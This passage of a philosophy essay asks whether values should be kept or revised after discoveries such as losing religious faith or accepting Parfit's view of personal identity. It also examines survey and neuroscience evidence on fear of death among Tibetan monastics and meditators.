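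Yudkowsky treats the loss of religious faith similarly. Someone who believed that "good" means "what God wants" could despair, or find the nearest thing to a God and obey that. Or she could go back to the feelings and intuitions that led her to the theory and work out what they amount to in a world without God. Yudkowsky expects most people confused in this way to find the last option the most appealing. That option differs from de Blanc's method, which is always to find the closest match.

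It is not always clear how far back to go. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice believes in private property and then worries about whether anyone can own atoms. She did not base her belief on a mistake about physics, so she can say that owning a table means owning its atoms without starting again. Belief in human rights is a harder case. Yudkowsky notes that Christian ideas about souls equal before God helped to produce opposition to slavery. Someone who thinks those ideas are false and goes back to the feelings people had before them might not arrive at human rights again. He leaves open which theories to keep, and considers letting one person look at the results of each approach and see which is horrifying.

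### If you had always known

Yudkowsky suggests finding a good reinterpretation by asking what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever said you should be upset about it.

The question separates the content of a discovery from the shock of it. Most of us did grow up knowing roughly what heat is, and we turn on the radiator without feeling any loss. The question also gives a sensible answer about Alfred, who would probably never have worried about whether Doggo was happy if he had always known that Doggo was a robot.

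Yudkowsky's question is less reliable when the truth ought to disturb people. Children who grow up knowing that their meat comes from slaughtered animals, where nobody suggests that this is upsetting, usually eat it happily. That may be because there is nothing wrong with it, or because people get used to whatever surrounds them as children. We can't use the question to tell which explanation is right, because the child it has us imagine grows up where no one objects. If we imagined a child who had always known the truth and had also heard the objections, we would have to decide which objections she heard and how well they were argued.

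The question also has an odd result for human rights. If belief in equal souls helped people to see slavery as wrong, a person who had always known there were no such souls might have cared less about slavery. Hardly anyone would want to change their mind about it for this reason. So we sometimes trust values we reached through a mistake more than the values we would have had without it.

### Discoveries that ought to change values

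Some people think reinterpretation is the wrong default for many discoveries. *Science-informed normativity* argues that most moral progress follows from improvements in our understanding of what exists, and that these improvements come mainly from science. On this view, we should often expect our values to change when we learn what the world contains. If someone said she no longer thought souls were a meaningful concept but still valued people's souls, most of us would call her irrational.

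A believer who loses her faith may have to revise her values as well as her beliefs. Many believers think that God's will is what makes other things good, and a believer like this loses her reason for valuing those things too. Someone who simply loved God may be more like a boy who hopes for snow on his birthday and wakes up to rain. He still likes snow, and he never thought that it was what made his presents worth having. She may likewise still value God, and have learned only that the world has less in it than she hoped.

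She may find that she still cares about most of them, and so learn that her feelings depended less on her theory than she thought. But if she stops caring about one, such as keeping the Sabbath, it would be strange to advise her to find a new object for the old feeling. She lost the desire because she learned that her reason for it was false, which is how correction by facts is supposed to work. An automatic preference for keeping values would interfere with that correction.

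Yudkowsky could accept all this, since he offers his rule only as a default for things that turn out to consist of other things. The disagreement is about discoveries that reduce something in a way that makes it seem less important. *Science-informed normativity* considers an egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure, and who becomes convinced by Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. He then has no single future self to favour. The essay suggests that a reasonable egoist will begin to care about people who are partly him, and so move closer to those who care about everyone.

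This suggestion depends on what counts as "reasonable", since the egoist could also go on acting as if he had one future self. As the essay acknowledges, people can always pretend to hold their old view of the world and act on their old values. Some standard has to rule this out, and our ideas of what is reasonable may themselves change as we learn more about minds. The essay proposes seeing whether different standards of rationality grow more alike as our understanding improves, and if they do, using the standard they are approaching. If they don't, "anything goes". This approach may be right for a philosopher with plenty of time, but the egoist has to decide now whether to save for his old age.

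We can at least look at people who already believe that there is no lasting self. If the essay is right about how a reasonable person responds to that belief, they should worry less than others about what will happen to them.

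## Fear of death among people who deny there is a self

Most people care about their own futures in a way they don't care about anyone else's. A woman who hears that somebody will be in agony tomorrow will want to know whether it will be her. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that this concern is linked to a mistaken view of what a person is, and described how his own concern changed when he gave up that view.

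In one of his arguments, Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. But it would be odd to call this as bad as death, because his relation to each of them contains everything he would need to survive. Parfit concluded that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R consists of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and overlapping chains of these connections. On this view people exist, but a person's life just consists of connected physical and mental events, with no soul or other "further fact" that makes them all hers.

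### Out of the glass tunnel

Before he accepted this, Parfit felt that he was moving ever faster through a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. Afterwards the walls seemed to disappear. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's, and his death seemed "less bad".

He got this relief partly by replacing the thought "I shall be dead" with the thought that no future experiences would be related in certain ways to his present ones. He could strengthen the effect by vividly imagining that surgeons were about to replace so much of his brain and body that there would be no real answer to whether he would survive. Going over his arguments again then stunned his concern for his future for a while.

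This is close to Brandt's procedure, since Parfit repeatedly and vividly rehearsed something he took to be true. But Parfit expected the concern to revive soon, as extinguished responses often do, and he said the prospect of great pain would still distress him greatly. He also never quite lost the old belief. He compared his doubts to the fear he felt looking down from a skyscraper window, knowing he was in no danger. He called his remaining fears irrational, whereas Brandt would have to call them rational if no amount of rehearsal could remove them.

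Some of the comfort may come from the wording. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) discusses Patrick Hummel's objection that finding comfort in a redescription seems to treat language as more important than reality. Parfit thought the new description helped because it reminded him what his death involves, but it is also much less vivid. A widow could describe her husband's death in the same terms, and if she felt better, we might wonder whether she had understood something or had only stopped picturing him.

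Parfit was reporting his own reactions, and he warned that other people's might differ.

### A survey of Tibetan monastics

Many Buddhist philosophers expect the reaction he had. They hold that people fear death because they believe in a lasting self, and that seeing through this illusion should remove the fear. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (*Death and the Self*, 2018) looked for this effect by comparing monastics in training at Tibetan monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi and Americans. They also asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars how a good Buddhist *ought* to answer some of the study's questions.

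To measure belief in a self, researchers asked 520 people, including 60 monastics, how connected they were with the people they expected to be in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). The participants also rated how much they agreed that they had a core self that never changes. Nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, then answered a questionnaire on what frightened them about the prospect of dying a year from now. Four of its 31 statements concerned fear of annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self".

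| Group | Connection with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of annihilation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) |
| Scholars' ideal | Not asked | 1.53 | 2.23 |

The monastics denied the self almost as firmly as the scholars thought they should, and every one of them rated their connection to themselves in five years at zero. But they feared annihilation far more than any other group. Nichols and colleagues overstate this in their abstract when they write that the monastics feared *death* more than anyone else. On all six kinds of fear in the questionnaire combined, the monastics scored about the same as most of the other groups.

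The monastics' score of 5.74 could be the result of misreading the scale, though nothing in the study suggests this, and it would be strange if they had misread it and the lay Tibetans hadn't. On the questionnaire, 1 meant that a statement was totally correct and 7 that it was totally incorrect, and the researchers reversed the numbers afterwards. If the monastics had assumed that 7 meant agreement, their real score would be 8 − 5.74 = 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. Anyone repeating the study could easily check this by reversing the scale.

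A separate task that did not use this scale gave similar results. People imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take the only dose of a medicine and live six months longer, or let a stranger with the same disease have it. They made this choice ten times, and the extra life the stranger would gain ranged from a month or less to more than five years. Of the 240 monastics, 72.1% kept the medicine every time, compared with 34.3% of Hindus, 31.2% of nonreligious Americans and 25.7% of American Christians. No lay Buddhists did this task.

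The choice to keep the medicine is weaker evidence of fear than the questionnaire. As Nichols and colleagues point out, a monastic may keep it because he expects to do more for the world than a stranger picked at random would. Still, the choice makes the fear scores harder to dismiss as a fluke.

The researchers also asked people what reassured them about death, and 95% of the monastics chose the thought that no self stays the same over time. So did 67% of the Hindus, although Hindus had expressed nearly as much belief in a core self as Americans had. People apparently choose this statement without believing it in a way that affects their other answers.

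The study's main limitation is that it compares groups at a single time. Nobody measured how much the monastics feared death before they learned the doctrine. Perhaps people who dread annihilation are more likely to enter a monastery, and the doctrine has calmed them somewhat.

### Evidence since 2018

Wilkinson thought the result was worth replicating in other groups who deny the self, but no direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. He also suggested several explanations for the result. Monastics may meditate regularly on dying, which could keep death on their minds and make them anxious. Or they may fear losing the near future, because even someone who accepts Parfit's view is closely connected with the person she will be next week.

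The second suggestion fits badly with the questionnaire, which asked about dying in a year. The monastics' ratings of their connection with themselves in a week, a year and five years averaged 6.1 out of 100. The five-year rating was zero, so the other two must add up to about 18. If they felt at least as connected with themselves in a week as in a year, the one-year rating was at most about 9. So by their own account, dying in a year would deprive them of a future with which they had almost no connection.

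*Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan Buddhists, attributes practitioners' fear of death to their intimate understanding of it, and reports that they use this fear to fight desire and attachment. If so, a frightened trainee may be doing what his tradition expects. The scholars' answers count against this, since they said a good Buddhist would have little fear of annihilation, but they may have been thinking of someone who had finished the training.

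None of the monastics was a long-term meditator, but a more recent study tested 38 meditators. In *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025), Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues measured the meditators' brain activity while they looked at faces. Each participant saw their own face or a stranger's, under a word about death or some other unpleasant word, and then a slightly altered face. The brain usually responds to the change, but in an earlier sample of ordinary people, the researchers could not detect this response when a person's own face appeared with a word about death. They took this to mean that the brain treats death as something that happens to others. The meditators did show the response, which the researchers interpreted as acceptance of death.

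Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025), in *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, found a different pattern among 50 people who had often taken ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink. On a yes-or-no version of the monastics' questionnaire, they reported much less fear than the ordinary sample (*d* = 1.16) and somewhat less than the meditators (*d* = 0.44), but their brains responded like those of the ordinary sample. So what people say about death may not match how they react to it automatically. However, the brain response may have little to do with fear, because among the ayahuasca users it was not significantly related to fear or anxiety about death.

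These are also comparisons between groups, and people who are already calm about death may be more willing to meditate for years. Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* by running a randomized trial of brief mindfulness practices. *Embracing change*, a more recent paper on ayahuasca users, cites the trial as evidence that such training reduces self-reported fear of death. But a person can practise mindfulness without changing her mind about whether she has a self.

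Meditators may lose their fear of death because they believe consciousness survives it, which is nearly the opposite of Parfit's reason. Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 long-term meditators for *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life* (2026). The most common view, held by 40%, was that consciousness continues after the body dies. Only 28.9% described death as a natural process to accept without fear or attachment.

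### Why the fear might have lasted

If the monastics' scores are accurate and studying the doctrine did not remove their fear, then on one reading the fear has passed Brandt's test. Parfit thought that natural selection would produce a special concern for one's own future, because animals without it would be more likely to die before they reproduced. Learning facts may not be enough to remove a concern that deep. Monastics also get encouragement that Brandt ruled out, since their teachers have prestige and may praise students who hold the right view. If the fear survived both the facts and this encouragement, it would probably survive the facts alone.

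Alternatively, the monastics may never have run the test properly. A student can memorise a doctrine and defend it in debate without ever picturing his own life as a series of connected events. Parfit had to imagine particular operations on his own brain before his concern faded, and even then it faded only briefly.

The monastics may also believe the doctrine only superficially, which is roughly what Nichols and colleagues think. When people remember a first kiss or look forward to a journey, the person in the scene seems to them to be the one now thinking about it, whatever they believe about selves. The researchers mention the Tibetan yogi Milarepa, who described finding his mother's bones in the ruins of his old home and wrote about his grief as something that had happened to *him*. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self learned from doctrines, which argument can remove,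 from an innate one that only prolonged meditation can dislodge.

This last reading has the advantage that it can explain why the monastics were *more* afraid than everyone else. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine may end a person's belief that he will continue into another life while leaving his sense of continuing through this one. Death would then threaten the only self he still feels he has. The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as other groups did, so on this reading they would have to expect a next life without expecting it to be theirs. That combination is strange but close to what their tradition teaches.

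Someone who believes only shallowly that there is no self has also not run Brandt's test, because the test requires considering a fact in an ideally vivid way, which leaves no doubt that it is true. But we can't infer that people doubt it from their fear of death. If we could, any fear that remained would show that the test had not been run, and no fear of death could ever pass.

Researchers could test for doubt about the no-self doctrine separately from fear of death. They might recruit novices who have not yet learned the doctrine, and randomly assign some to study it and others to spend the same time applying it vividly to their own memories and plans. Months later, in a different place, they would measure the novices' fear of annihilation. They would also find out, without asking about selves, whether the novices still dreaded the pain of next week's dental visit as *their own*.

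If fear of death fell only among those who had applied the doctrine of no-self to their own lives, ordinary study would seem not to present the doctrine vividly enough. If the novices no longer treated next week's pain as specially theirs but still feared annihilation, there would be good reason to think that the fear had survived the facts. If they still dreaded their own future pain as much as before, their belief in the doctrine was probably shallow.

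Comparing long-term meditators with scholars who hold the same doctrine would help too. However, meditation can change a person's sense of self in more than one way. *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here* (Lindahl and Britton, 2019) distinguishes six changes that meditators reported, including losing the sense of owning their experiences and of controlling their actions. Researchers would have to say in advance which of these ought to reduce the fear of death.

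### Whether to keep the concern

We can't judge whether concern for one's own survival passes Brandt's test without assuming that there is no lasting self. The philosophers Richard Swinburne and Roderick Chisholm rejected Parfit's view. If they were right, the monastics have been rehearsing a false claim, and a fear that survives this has not thereby passed the test. Brandt would also have to decide whether a disputed philosophical claim counts as available information.

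How the denial of a self bears on the fear of death depends on which version of the claim we assume. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit said that he did not accept the Buddhist no-self view, because he believed that persons exist. He thought only that we are not the kind of thing we take ourselves to be. The Buddhist view removes the object of our concern for our own survival, while Parfit's view explains what that object consists of and so leaves us something to be concerned about.

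Suppose a monk accepts Parfit's version of the view that there is no self, yet still dreads the end of his life. By Brandt's test, his dread is irrational if repeatedly bringing that view to mind ends it. If the dread disappears for an hour and then returns, the verdict depends on when he checks.

On the adviser model, a fully informed Tashi would probably advise the actual Tashi to stop lying awake over death but to keep taking care on icy paths. It is unclear, though, why the informed Tashi should care what happens to the actual one. Most advisers would care if they were about to turn back into their actual selves, but this one has fully absorbed the idea that no lasting self will make the change. If he has therefore lost his special concern for his own future, turning back gives him no special reason to look after Tashi. He might still help out of compassion, but then he could just as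 well tell Tashi to give the last dose of medicine to a stranger, which may be good advice but isn't about what is good for Tashi.

If Tashi reinterpreted his concern, he would keep it and attach it to his memories, plans and character. Parfit's Moderate Claim is that Relation R gives a person reason for special concern. On the Extreme Claim, only the further fact could have given Tashi such a reason, and since there is no further fact, he has none. Parfit once compared the further fact to the sun and the psychological connections to a daytime moon, which may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun sets. But he admitted that Swinburne could reject the comparison, and he knew of no argument that refuted either claim. Without such an argument, a default in favour of keeping values would lead Tashi to keep his concern.

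Wilkinson recounts an argument by Mark Johnston that if identity can't matter because it consists of things that don't matter in themselves, then nothing can matter, because everything consists of particles that don't matter in themselves. Parfit replied that the cases differ. Once we know about someone's physical and psychological connections, calling him the same person only redescribes what we know, whereas an arrangement of particles can have value that the particles lack. The reply keeps Parfit's view from implying that nothing matters, but it doesn't show that the connections matter less than we thought identity did.

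Tashi might keep only part of his concern. In the interview, Parfit distinguished several kinds of concern. Tashi wants to live long enough to finish translating a text, and he can care about the man he will be next year much as he cares about a friend. Both fit the connections well. But he also anticipates his own future experiences, which he can't do with a friend's, and Parfit suspected that this kind of concern is partly tied to the false belief. Any concern Tashi keeps may also be weaker for the more distant future. Parfit thought a person could rationally care less about himself in forty years than about himself tomorrow, because fewer connections will hold.

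The verdicts differ most if the rehearsal succeeds. Suppose that after years of vivid practice Tashi no longer minds whether he lives or dies. By Brandt's test, his old concern was irrational and he is better off without it. If the default is to keep one's values, he has given up a concern that still had an object, since his memories and his half-finished translation are as real as ever. His adviser, if the adviser still cares about him, might want him to regain some of that concern, because a man who doesn't mind dying may not show a doctor the lump in his neck. Wilkinson sees a similar drawback in using these ideas against grief. The more they console someone, the more they may do so by weakening her attachment to the person she has lost.
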